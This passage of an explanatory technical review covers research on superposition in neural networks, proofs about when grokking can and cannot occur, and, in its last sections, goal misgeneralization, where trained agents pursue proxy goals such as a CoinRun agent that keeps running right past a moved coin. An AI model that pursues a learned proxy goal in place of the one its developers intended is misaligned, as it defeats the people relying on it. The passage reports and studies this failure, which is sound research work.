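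These formulas cover only a few natural arrangements, so there could be a better one. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out b, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. He found another arrangement, with both weights close to 1/√2, when features are common and both are important. This is the blended solution that ties for best in the linear network. It is better in McGrath's version because without b the loss from a dedicated direction is p/3, while the loss from blending is still p/3 − p²/4. He also found that the best weights shift smoothly in some regions, which explains a blurred patch on the map. Researchers at Redwood Research reproduced the maps and found that they look quite different with other activation functions, so the boundaries' locations are specific to the ReLU.

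With more features, the directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a direction to itself has D = 1, and a feature in an opposite pair has D = 1/2. The values clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms. Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel one another. The fractions always add up to m or less, as Shi and colleagues note, so superposition divides the available dimensions among more features without adding dimensions.

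The shapes depend on the details of the model. When the researchers made one feature of a pentagon about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network dropped that feature and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. They suspected that the geometry was partly a quirk of their toy model, and later work supports that suspicion. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that narrow networks represent some features and drop others even when all the features are identical, while wide networks represent them all.

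Shi and colleagues also describe a variant by Scherlis and others with its own quadratic loss function, which depends on the average fourth power of the features as well as their variance. For features with mean 0 and variance 1, sharing a dimension can lower the loss only if the average fourth power exceeds 3, its value for a bell curve. A feature that is usually 0 and otherwise equally likely to be +a or −a meets this condition when it is active less than a third of the time. How rarely features are active has no effect on the best linear solution, but it can determine whether they share a dimension once the objective depends on more than variances.

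### Does superposition need a nonlinearity?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "doesn't occur in linear models", but the earlier example of four classes in two dimensions produced it by changing only the loss. Roe and Goldstein tested a similar idea in *Alternative Models of Superposition* in 2025 by training a network. They argued that the ReLU in the original network mainly reduces the loss caused by interference. It removes negative outputs but does not change which output is largest. An objective that rewards getting the active feature right and tolerates noise elsewhere should therefore produce superposition without a ReLU.

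The experiment used a network with the ReLU removed, 100 features and two dimensions. Each training example had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1. Every other feature was present with probability 0.95, at a value between 0 and 0.1, so nearly every example contained interference. The loss was the squared error on the target's output alone. In the test, one feature was switched on at a time, and the network was right if that feature's own output was the largest. It got 31 of the 100 features right. Mistakes occurred where a neighbouring direction was slightly longer than the correct one. When the training examples contained only the target feature, the network easily got more than 50 right.

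Commenters on the post objected that the new loss makes the task far too easy. One had tried almost the same loss at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and had always found that ignoring inactive features made the problem unrealistically simple. A network has to store its features and also read them back with little interference. Another said that scoring only the target "feels like cheating", because the claim about linear models concerned reconstructing the whole input, which this network would do badly.

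Suppose we space 100 feature directions of length 1 evenly around a circle. When one feature is active alone, its own output is the largest, but its two nearest neighbours' outputs are 99.8% as large. Under the original reconstruction loss, with equal importances and no ReLU, this arrangement has a loss of 4,900σ², fifty times the 98σ² from keeping two features and dropping the rest.

The loss also hides a selection step, because something outside the network has to select which output to score. Roe and Goldstein wrote that this might count as "a covert non-linearity". In reply to the charge of cheating, they agreed that the experiment works only because the target is selected. But they thought that real networks might well have an effective way of handling heavy interference, which would make the setting worth studying. They had spent about 30 hours on the work and did not claim to be confident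 in it.

Both sides have a point, but about different parts of a network. A language model's final layer scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training rewards a high probability for the correct one. The right output mainly needs to stand out from the others, as in Roe and Goldstein's setting. Their loss is still more lenient than a language model's, in which high scores for wrong tokens lower the probability of the right one. The objection is stronger for the inner layers, where there is no designated target and later layers may need several features at once. The theorem still holds in either case, because Roe and Goldstein changed its premise about the loss.

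The amount of error that can be tolerated matters just as much. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if only a few features are active at once, a layer can hold exponentially many features that a linear readout can access. This is compatible with the linear bound because the two results use different standards of success. For example, a feature that equals 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.001. A readout that is always off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, about ten times the error from guessing the average every time. Yet rounding that readout to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives the right answer in every case.

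### Correlated features

The proof also assumed that features are uncorrelated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* and found superposition that a linear readout can decode. If features tend to occur together, overlap between their directions can help. When "December" appears in a text, for example, leakage from it into the output for "Christmas" is more often right than wrong. With correlated features, the bound for equally important features becomes the sum of the n − m smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the directions in which the data vary least. If the data vary almost entirely in m directions, this sum is close to zero, and a linear network can recover all n features almost perfectly.

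Prieto and colleagues tested this with 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, like those of the months. A linear network arranged them in a circle. A ReLU network did the same when it had fewer than six dimensions, but with six to ten it arranged them in opposite pairs. They also trained ReLU networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. The month names formed a circle, and words with related meanings clustered together, especially when the network was narrow or training used weight decay. Weight decay favours this solution because its squared weights sum to about m, compared with about n when the network gives every feature a full-length direction and relies on the ReLU.

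Strongly correlated features are still distinct unless the correlation is perfect. The words "December" and "Christmas" are correlated, for example, but each often appears without the other. Elhage and colleagues had already studied correlated features and seen some of them merge. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the data, since every direction in the earlier experiments carried substantial variance, so merging two features lost information.

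### Computing with more features than neurons

Networks have to compute with their features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, which takes two neurons per feature if none are shared. When the features were rare enough, individual neurons helped compute several absolute values.

In a similar experiment, Braun and others trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 rare features. Its loss was lower than it could have achieved by computing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, which suggested that it was computing in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* instead traced the gain to a side connection that had unintentionally mixed a little of each input into the targets for other features. Without this mixing, the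 advantage disappeared.

The linear bound explains both results. This network has ReLUs in the middle, but its outputs are weighted sums of its 50 neurons. With unmixed targets that are active as rarely as in the later experiments, no weights can improve on the half-and-half solution by even 1% under squared loss. Mixing makes the targets correlated, which lowers the bound. The bound did not apply to Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network because it had a final ReLU. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) likewise treats the dispute as being about how a trained network decodes its features.

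Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the side connection, kept the linear readout and changed the loss to the average fourth power of the error. An error of 1 on one output has the same squared loss as errors of 0.71 on two outputs, but splitting the error this way halves the fourth-power loss. The network learned all 100 features about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the half-and-half solution. Each feature activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron was shared by ten to twelve features. In every case they tried, moving one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons made the other feature the network's strongest output. Every exponent they tested between 2.5 and 8 gave a similar solution, while squared loss gave the half-and-half solution again.

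ReLUs and rare features were therefore not enough to produce superposition in this network, but changing the loss produced it. The network is small, its task is artificial, and its outputs fall somewhat short of the correct values.

### Evidence from language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers cannot repeat these tests directly on one. They can find directions in its activations that respond to a single concept more cleanly than individual neurons do, and Barez and colleagues report that altering some of these directions changes the model's behaviour. But a model without superposition could have such directions too, so evidence for superposition has to suggest that there are more features than dimensions.

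One such line of evidence is how loss falls as models get wider. In 2025, Liu and others predicted that loss in a toy model with strong superposition should fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width, because the squared overlap between randomly spread directions in m dimensions averages 1/m. They fitted open language models and found that loss fell as (1/m)^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04. Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis treats every token as a feature and covers only the final layer, where tokens are scored. A matching exponent also does not establish that overlap causes the loss.

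Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for a sign of computation in superposition. According to theory, a network that computes this way must keep correcting small errors caused by interference, and must treat feature directions differently from others when it does. They nudged the activations of language models in various directions and modelled the effect with an exponent q. If q is 2, the response can single out at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which is too few for superposition. An exponent above 2 removes that limit. They found q above 2 for directions that other methods had identified as meaningful, and about 2 for random directions and for the directions of greatest variance. In a toy model with known features, q was also above 2 along the true features and fell towards 2 as the direction rotated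 away from them. This is what we would expect if language models compute in superposition, though the experiments do not measure how many features there are.

Other findings suggest that the original toy model is wrong in its details, even if superposition is common. In that model, features are unrelated and interference is a nuisance to be kept small. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that overlap between features in language models encodes how concepts are related, at least for a fairly small set of human-rated concepts. This agrees with the clusters that Prieto and colleagues obtained from correlated words.

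Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed in their toy networks, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. If the same mechanism operates in larger networks, training a network to resist such inputs should reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimated superposition in trained networks and found that this training reduced it when the task was demanding for the network's size, but that the number of features could grow on simple tasks. The estimates rely on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into candidate features, so any mistakes the autoencoders make carry over to the estimates.

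For safety work, the overlap causes difficulties even where its exact geometry is unknown. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes connections between features that arise from overlap and play no useful part in the computation. Researchers can often work around these connections when explaining a model's behaviour on one input, but Olah and colleagues consider them a central problem for drawing conclusions about the model's behaviour in general.

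## How grokking was ruled out for kernels and then proved for ridge regression

The result excluding grokking holds only for a certain task, just as the one excluding superposition holds only for certain losses and data. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network in the kernel regime cannot learn modular addition from a small share of the examples. Linear models with fixed features do grok on other tasks, although the proof agreed with a widespread view that grokking happens only when a network learns new features. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) gives an end-to-end proof of grokking for ridge regression, a standard statistical method.

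### Periodic features in modular arithmetic

Modular arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 97, for example, 60 + 50 = 13. Power and colleagues discovered grokking in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) reproduced the effect in a simpler network with two layers of weights, squaring as its nonlinearity, and no weight decay. Each number enters this network as a list of p entries, with a 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else. The list for 5 is no closer to the list for 6 than to the list for 90, so the network must learn from the examples how the numbers relate.

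Gromov also wrote down weights that solve the problem. Each hidden unit turns the two numbers a and b into waves, cos A and cos B, where A = 2πka/p, B = 2πkb/p and k is the unit's frequency. It adds the waves and squares the result, which produces the term

2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The first part is a wave in a + b, which is what the task requires. The output for each candidate answer adds up these waves over all hidden units. With suitable phases, the waves reinforce one another at the right answer and mostly cancel at the others. Networks trained by gradient descent reached weights close to this form. A measure of how periodic the weights were rose slowly from the start of training, then much faster around the time test accuracy jumped.

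Gromov concluded from this that grokking is "likely to be intimately connected to feature learning". Once the training loss has fallen far enough, it can fall further only if the model learns the right features. Models with random, fixed features, including infinitely wide networks in the kernel regime, did not grok, "at least on the tasks that involve modular functions".

### Why kernel learners fail at modular addition

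Mohamadi and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about kernel methods. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training example:

prediction for x = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ)

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. The learner must fix K before it receives the data, and training chooses only the coefficients c. A network trained with squared loss in the kernel regime behaves like such a learner, with K computed from the network's gradients at its starting weights.

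In one version of the task, the input is a triple (a, b, c) and the learner has to indicate whether a + b = c modulo p. There are p³ triples, and p² of them are correct. The proof uses the symmetry of the problem:

1. At the start, the learner treats all the numbers alike. Each has its own input position, and the starting weights for all positions come from the same distribution. If we rename the numbers in the training data, training yields the same predictions under the new names, on average over the random starting weights.
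2. The learner's average error on the addition table therefore equals its average error over all the tables we can make by renaming the values of a, b and c separately. Most of these tables look nothing like addition.
3. Write each table as a list of p³ numbers, with a 1 for every correct triple and a 0 for every other. The list has a squared length of p². A kernel learner can match it only with combinations of its n functions, which depend on the triples in the training set and not on which of them are correct.
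4. The renamed tables point in so many directions that no fixed direction matches many of them. All the tables share an average value of 1/p, which accounts for p of the squared length. Beyond that, each further direction captures only about 1/p on average.
5. The n functions together can therefore capture at most about p + n/p out of p². To capture any constant share, n has to grow in proportion to p³.

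Always answering 0 gives a loss that serves as a yardstick. Relative to it, the kernel learner's expected loss over all triples is at least

1 − 1/p − (n/p³)e^(2/(p−1))

For p = 97, this bound is about 0.99 − 1.02s, where s = n/p³. A lookup table that stored a share s of the triples and answered 0 for the rest would have a relative loss of 1 − s, so the kernel learner can hardly improve on memorising. Even when s is one half, its loss is at least 48% of the loss from always answering 0. The same bound applies when the learner receives a pair (a, b) and has to give the answer, but with s = n/p², the share of all pairs.

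Mohamadi and colleagues also proved that a moderately wide network can fit its training data perfectly without leaving the kernel regime. Together, the two theorems explain the first stage of grokking.

Outside the kernel regime, far fewer examples are enough. A network with at least 8p hidden units that fits its training data, and whose largest weight is about as small as a perfect fit allows, needs on the order of p² of the p³ triples, or p^(5/3) of the p² pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. The required share of the examples shrinks towards zero as p grows, whereas it stays constant for a kernel learner. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that such networks exist by building one out of waves, much as Gromov had. They showed only by experiment that gradient descent finds them when there is a slight penalty on the largest weight.

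The kernel bound concerns squared loss and does not imply low accuracy. A learner that outputs 0.02 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer is always correct, yet its squared loss is almost as high as if it always output 0. Whether kernel learners must also have low accuracy on modular addition was left open. The bound also depends on fixing the kernel in advance, because any learner counts as a kernel method if its kernel may depend on the training data.

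### Leaving the kernel regime

A symmetric network that reaches low loss on modular addition from few enough examples must therefore have left the kernel regime at some point. Two groups had already proposed in 2023 that this departure explains grokking. They call the kernel regime "lazy" and the feature-learning regime "rich".

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) studies a task in which the target is the square of one hidden combination of D inputs. A kernel method needs on the order of D² examples to learn it, while a network that finds the hidden combination needs only about D. With a training set between these sizes, a network can first fit the data roughly as a kernel method would, then generalize only once its features align with the hidden combination.

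To test this, they multiplied the network's output by a factor α, as Chizat and colleagues had done to move networks in and out of the kernel regime. A larger α lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and a small α removed it. Changing α alone gradually eliminated grokking in a one-layer transformer that groks modular addition. The delay also depended on how badly the initial features suited the task and on the amount of data. Grokking cannot occur with unlimited data, because training loss and test loss are then the same.

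These experiments also counted against an earlier explanation, that weight decay causes grokking by slowly shrinking the weights. Kumar and colleagues used no weight decay, and their networks' weights grew during training. They suggested that large starting weights had seemed to matter because they put a network in the kernel regime, which a large α does equally well. Nam and colleagues therefore regard grokking as a case of poor initialisation. A developer can avoid the delay by making the starting weights smaller relative to the target, for instance by scaling the target up.

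Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, did use weight decay, and explained why the change can be so abrupt. Their networks start with weights multiplied by a large factor α and train with a small weight decay λ. While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the data, so the features barely move. Meanwhile weight decay shrinks the weights, whose scale after time t is roughly

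αe^(−λt)

The scale falls to about 1 at t = (ln α)/λ, and the network then leaves the kernel regime. Lyu and colleagues proved that shortly before this time the network classifies as a kernel method would, and that shortly afterwards it is close to a solution that separates the classes by a wide margin for the size of its weights. Halving λ doubles this time, while a tenfold increase in α adds only a fixed amount to it.

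Their experiments on modular addition with p = 97 followed this pattern. A two-layer ReLU network trained on 40% of the pairs reached perfect training accuracy within a million steps, but its test accuracy stayed near chance until it had trained for about ten times as long. Larger starting weights or a smaller weight decay delayed the jump in test accuracy. Without weight decay, the network still eventually generalized perfectly, but it improved gradually.

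The same theory also predicts the reverse of grokking, in which a network generalizes well at first and then suddenly gets worse. This should happen when the kernel solution suits the task and the later solution does not. Lyu and colleagues built such a case, which they called "misgrokking". Test accuracy was perfect, then dropped sharply while training accuracy stayed perfect. A developer who stopped testing once both were perfect would have missed the drop.

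Mohamadi and colleagues measured the kernel as their networks trained. In two-layer networks and in a one-layer transformer, it changed very little until the network had fitted the training data, then changed drastically. Smaller starting weights narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy and eventually closed it, but the networks then took longer to learn anything.

The case is strong for modular addition. The theorem identifies a barrier that holds only in the kernel regime, the measurements show networks leaving that regime at about the right time, and adjusting how soon they leave changes the delay. Parts of the general theory are less complete. Xu and colleagues object that Lyu and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that training approaches a point meeting certain necessary conditions for the best solution, which is generally not enough to prove grokking. *A Theoretical Framework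 for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) analyses a fast phase that ends at the kernel solution and a slow one that leads to the feature-learning solution, but Xu and colleagues point out that it does not prove that the first solution generalizes badly and the second well. The causal relationship between the size of the weights and delayed generalization also "remains unclear", according to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025).

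### Grokking without new features

In October 2023, before Mohamadi and colleagues published their theorem, *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) reported grokking in a model that has no features to learn. A linear "student" is trained to match the outputs of a linear "teacher" on random inputs, and a prediction counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε.

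Gradient descent corrects the student's errors faster in directions where the training inputs vary more. When there are few training examples, the inputs happen to hardly vary in some directions. Errors in those directions barely affect the training loss, but they raise the test loss as much as errors of the same size in any other direction, because new inputs vary equally in every direction. Test loss therefore falls later than training loss.

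Let r be the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For r below 1 and a small ε, the delay between training accuracy and test accuracy reaching 95% is about

ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

At a learning rate of 0.01, this comes to about 40 steps for r = 0.1 and about 56,000 steps for r = 0.9. If r is above 1 and there is no weight decay, the student never generalizes perfectly, because the training inputs do not vary in some directions.

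The threshold makes the improvement look sudden. When test loss falls from 100ε to ε/4, test accuracy climbs from 8% to 95%, although the loss declines smoothly. Levi and colleagues concluded that grokking in this setting is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy" and involves no step from memorising to understanding. That criticism does not apply to Gromov's network, where the late improvement was real by either measure. Its test loss peaked just before accuracy rose, and the loss then fell.

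Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, looked for grokking in other kinds of model and found it in a linear classifier, but only in contrived circumstances. The classifier had two training points, and each input contained one useful quantity and three irrelevant ones. The useful quantity had a starting weight of 0.0005, and each irrelevant one had 0.9. The classifier fitted both points early, and weight decay then slowly reduced its reliance on the irrelevant quantities.

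Gaussian processes, which predict the value for a new input from its similarity to the training examples, grokked under more ordinary conditions. One task was to decide whether the number of 1s among three inputs was odd or even, with 37 random inputs mixed in. Neither the linear classifier nor the Gaussian processes grokked without a penalty on complexity. Miller and colleagues therefore proposed that grokking can occur whenever a learner first reaches a complicated solution that fits the data and a penalty then moves it towards a simpler one. In small neural networks, the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of irrelevant inputs added.

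These Gaussian processes adjusted their kernels during training, so they do not meet the premise that the kernel is fixed in advance. Neither do the recursive feature machines that Mallinar and others trained on modular arithmetic in 2025. These are kernel methods that repeatedly update their features from the data, without training a neural network by gradient descent. They also grok, which is consistent with the kernel bound. Modular addition requires a method that adapts its features, but that method need not be a neural network.

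### The proof for ridge regression

Ridge regression is linear regression with weight decay. Its features stay fixed during training, as in the kernel regime. Xu and colleagues begin with the simplest target, zero for every input, so the ideal weights are all zero.

Two weights are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at 1. The only training input is (1, 0), while in new inputs x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero with variance 1. At every step, gradient descent multiplies

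w₁ by 1 − η(1 + λ)

w₂ by 1 − ηλ

where η is the step size and λ the weight decay. The 1 added to λ in the first factor is the curvature of the training loss in that direction, which reflects how strongly the data constrain w₁. The training input has a zero in the second position, so the data have no effect on w₂, and only weight decay shrinks it. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the factors are 0.89999 and 0.99999. It takes about 22 steps for w₁ to fall to a tenth of its starting value and about 230,000 steps for w₂.

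| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Squared training error | Average squared test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 230,000 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The training error falls to 0.01 by step 22, and the test error reaches the same level more than 200,000 steps later. In those steps, the model is only losing a random starting weight that the training example could not correct, and it learns nothing new from the data.

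With m features and n training examples, the data have no effect in at least m − n directions. Xu and colleagues extended the proof to any target that the fixed features can represent exactly. They proved each stage of grokking separately. The model fits the training data early, its test error stays high long afterwards, and eventually the test error becomes small. The proof requires enough examples, sufficiently more features than examples, and a small enough weight decay λ. Their upper bound on the time to fit the training data does not depend on λ, while their lower bound on the time to generalize is proportional to 1/λ. A developer could therefore make the delay as long as desired by reducing weight decay, or shorten it by increasing it.

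In experiments on ridge regression with 1,000 features and 100 examples, the observed times followed the predicted trends. Halving λ roughly doubled the time to generalize, and both times grew logarithmically with the size of the starting weights.

Xu and colleagues then trained ReLU networks with random hidden weights, adjusting only the output layer. Gromov had found that this kind of random-feature model did not grok modular tasks, but it did grok when trained to imitate a single ReLU unit. A smaller weight decay again lengthened the delay. Larger starting weights had little effect on the delay but widened the gap between training and test loss during it.

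The match is looser for two-layer ReLU networks in which both layers learn. Xu and colleagues found that fitting and generalization times changed with weight decay, sample size and starting weights in the same directions as in ridge regression, but the formulas do not predict the number of steps. The test also used the zero target, which a network can reach just by shrinking its weights, so it does not show whether the same pattern holds for tasks that require new features. Xu and colleagues tried to prove grokking for a two-layer network that leaves the kernel regime, but could not, even with a zero target. They could not rule out early generalization, because small changes across many hidden units can add up to good predictions even if each unit stays close to its starting weights.

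### One name for several mechanisms

The ridge regression proof and the kernel bound are both correct. Mohamadi and colleagues proved a limit on how well a kernel learner can ever do on modular addition with a given amount of data. Their bound does not apply to tasks that fixed features can handle, and a kernel learner may still take a long time to generalize on such a task. So the fact that kernel learners cannot grok modular addition does not imply that grokking requires feature learning.

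The researchers were mostly careful not to overgeneralize. Gromov restricted the remark about random features to modular tasks, and Mohamadi and colleagues limited their main conclusion to modular addition. But people can easily mistake a result about one task and one kind of learner for a fact about grokking in general. For example, Mohamadi and colleagues list the earlier explanation by Levi and colleagues among "other feature learning mechanisms", even though that model is linear and its features never change.

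In the contrapositive argument, "grokking" did not mean the same thing in the theorem as it did in some of the observations. The experiments show the same pattern, but that pattern has at least four causes.

| Setting | Why test performance improves late | Do the features change? | Is weight decay or a similar penalty needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks on modular addition | Useful periodic features form slowly | Yes | No, but it speeds up the change |
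| Linear student and teacher | Training inputs vary little in some directions | No | No, if examples outnumber dimensions |
| Ridge regression | Random starting weights decay slowly where the data have no effect | No | Yes |
| Gaussian processes | Training slowly adjusts the kernel's settings | The kernel changes | Yes, in the cases tested |

Researchers also disagree about how abrupt the improvement must be to count as grokking. Miller and colleagues accept gradual improvement. Xu and colleagues define grokking by when the training and test losses cross chosen thresholds, and they note that in regression the test loss usually declines smoothly. When they instead scored each prediction as right or wrong, accuracy in their linear model also had the familiar plateau and late rise.

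Accuracy curves alone cannot distinguish between these causes of grokking, and each calls for a different check during training. In ridge regression, if the weights are still shrinking after the training error has levelled off, test performance may still change. In Gromov's network, periodic weights gave some early indication, but a developer would have had to know to look for them.

### Delayed generalization in language models

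How often language models grok is much less clear. Xu and colleagues cite three papers from 2024 and 2025 that report grokking in large language models. The papers cover how much data language models need before they generalize, implicit reasoning in transformers, and using a weaker model's embeddings (its numerical representations of inputs) to make grokking happen sooner. The experiments that most directly test the move out of the kernel regime used one-layer transformers, far smaller than any language model in use, on modular addition.

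None of the proofs covers the training of a language model. The ridge regression theorem assumes fixed features and squared loss, and the kernel bound depends on a symmetry between symbols that words lack, since some words are far more common than others. Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking disappears with unlimited data, which suggests that it should be rare for text a model reads only once, because the model can't fit such text before being tested on it. Small sets of examples that a model sees repeatedly, as in some fine-tuning, are closer to the conditions in which researchers have observed long delays.

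Gromov suggested another reason grokking might go unnoticed. A network trained on realistic data may learn many features, each with its own small jump, and the jumps could add up to what looks like a smooth curve. If so, a developer might find sudden changes by tracking separate skills, even when the overall loss changes smoothly. Jeffares and van der Schaar, however, argued in 2025 that grokking may appear only in very specific situations.

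In 2025, Prieto, Barsbey and others found that some networks trained without regularisation, such as weight decay, failed to grok because of rounding errors in the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Proofs about gradient descent normally assume exact arithmetic, though the theorems seldom list that assumption.

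## Why ideal training can exclude goal misgeneralization when real training does not

An agent that stores a separate action for every state cannot show goal misgeneralization, because it does not generalize at all. Suppose such an agent trains on CoinRun, with the coin always at the right end of the level. It keeps a table with one row for each state of the game, and each state includes the coin's position. Training changes only the rows for states the agent visits. If we then move the coin, every state is new, and the agent looks up rows that still contain their random starting values. It wanders with no tendency to head for the coin or the end of the level.

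Langosco and colleagues would class this as incompetence. Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent pursues a goal and one in which it follows a fixed rule without a goal. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the reward is low and the goal explanation fits the path better. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that kept going to the goal's old position and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one path and moved randomly everywhere else.

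The exclusion result for the table is true, but we can't infer anything from it about agents that apply what they learn in some states to others. A table can hold any policy, including one that runs to the end of every level. But nothing the agent learns in one state affects what it does in another, and goal misgeneralization arises through that kind of influence. The exclusion also depends on what the rows record. If they left out the coin's position, one row would serve for every coin position, and the trained agent would run past a coin that had moved. Complete tables are also impractical. A 13-by-13 maze in which any square may contain a wall has more than 10⁵⁰ layouts, so a useful agent has to generalize across states.

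### A linear model that relies on a proxy

A linear model generalizes, and it can come to rely on a proxy during training even though its best solution ignores the proxy. Let x be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the target equal x. The model's inputs are x and a proxy z, which equals 2x in 99.9% of cases and −2x in the other 0.1%. The model predicts w₁x + w₂z. Only the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 fit every case, so exact least squares finds them, and the resulting model does not rely on the proxy.

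Gradient descent takes a long time to reach the minimum. In this example, both weights start at zero, the step size is 0.1, and the loss is half the average squared error. The loss has a curvature of about 5 in the direction (1, 2), so each step halves the error in that direction. The curvature is only 0.0032 in the perpendicular direction, (2, −1), because changing the weights in this direction affects the predictions only in flipped cases, which are rare.

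After ten steps the weights are close to (0.2, 0.4). In a normal case with x = 1, the model answers 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, which is right. In a flipped case it answers 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The weights leave this point on a time scale of

1/(0.1 × 0.0032) ≈ 3,100 steps

The optimum excludes goal misgeneralization, but a model can still misgeneralize before training reaches it. The answer in the flipped case becomes positive after about 1,500 steps and reaches 0.9 after about 8,700. A developer watching the loss would have little reason to wait that long, since the average squared error is already below 0.01 after four steps.

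The delay can be far longer with other losses. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied almost the same data with the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss common in classifiers. The solution that separates the classes by the widest margin ignores the proxy, and gradient descent approaches it in the limit. But the proxy's contribution, relative to the true feature's, falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time. They also trained neural networks on images with an added proxy, duplicating the images in which the proxy agreed with the label until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplicates do not change the widest-margin solution, yet these networks relied more on the proxy than networks trained on equal numbers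 of both kinds of image.

Weight decay can move the optimum. With a weight decay of 0.01, the best weights in the linear example become about (0.39, 0.30), and the model answers −0.2 in a flipped case no matter how long it trains. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses this effect for linear regression with many inputs. It measures reliance on the proxy by replacing the true feature with an unrelated one, such as a boat with a truck against the same blue sea, and checking whether the output still follows the old label. Reliance is zero on average without weight decay but generally appears with it, and the amount of weight decay that gives the lowest test error lies in a range where reliance is positive and rising. A developer who tunes weight decay on ordinary test data would therefore end up with a model that relies somewhat on the proxy.

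In a nonlinear network, the true feature may also be harder to learn than the proxy. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a task in which the right answer depends on whether two inputs differ, a rule no linear model can compute. A third input usually predicts the answer. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns to use the third input first, and exponentially fast. If counterexamples, where the third input predicts the wrong answer, become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on them tends to zero, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut. If counterexamples keep a constant share of the data, the paper gives preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule, though it does not forget the shortcut. The proof assumes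 small starting weights, large batches and a set number of training steps.

### From a proxy feature to a proxy goal

None of these models has a goal. The linear model gives one answer and stops, so if it relies on the proxy, the only result is a wrong answer. A learned goal, together with the skill to pursue it, should explain many choices in different situations.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents have such consistent preferences. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in small mazes, then had each agent choose between the objects in all 276 pairs from a set of 24. Training had rewarded only one object per maze, so it didn't require the agents to choose consistently between other objects. Yet with one score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, Brown and Young could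 predict which object an agent would reach more often for about 90% of the remaining pairs.

Some of these preferences came from earlier training. Agents that had learned to seek one object and were then retrained on another still favoured features of the first. When the two objects shared a feature, agents developed a much weaker preference for the new object's other feature. A similar effect occurs in the linear example, because once the proxy accounts for nearly all of the target, there is little error left for learning the true feature.

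One agent can also have more than one proxy goal. The CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues had an actor that chose actions and a critic that predicted the return. The critic's proxy was being at the wall at the end of the level. It gave the highest values to positions next to that wall, and the presence of the coin made no significant difference. The actor's proxy was moving right. When the experimenters let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases.

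### Levels that distinguish the two goals

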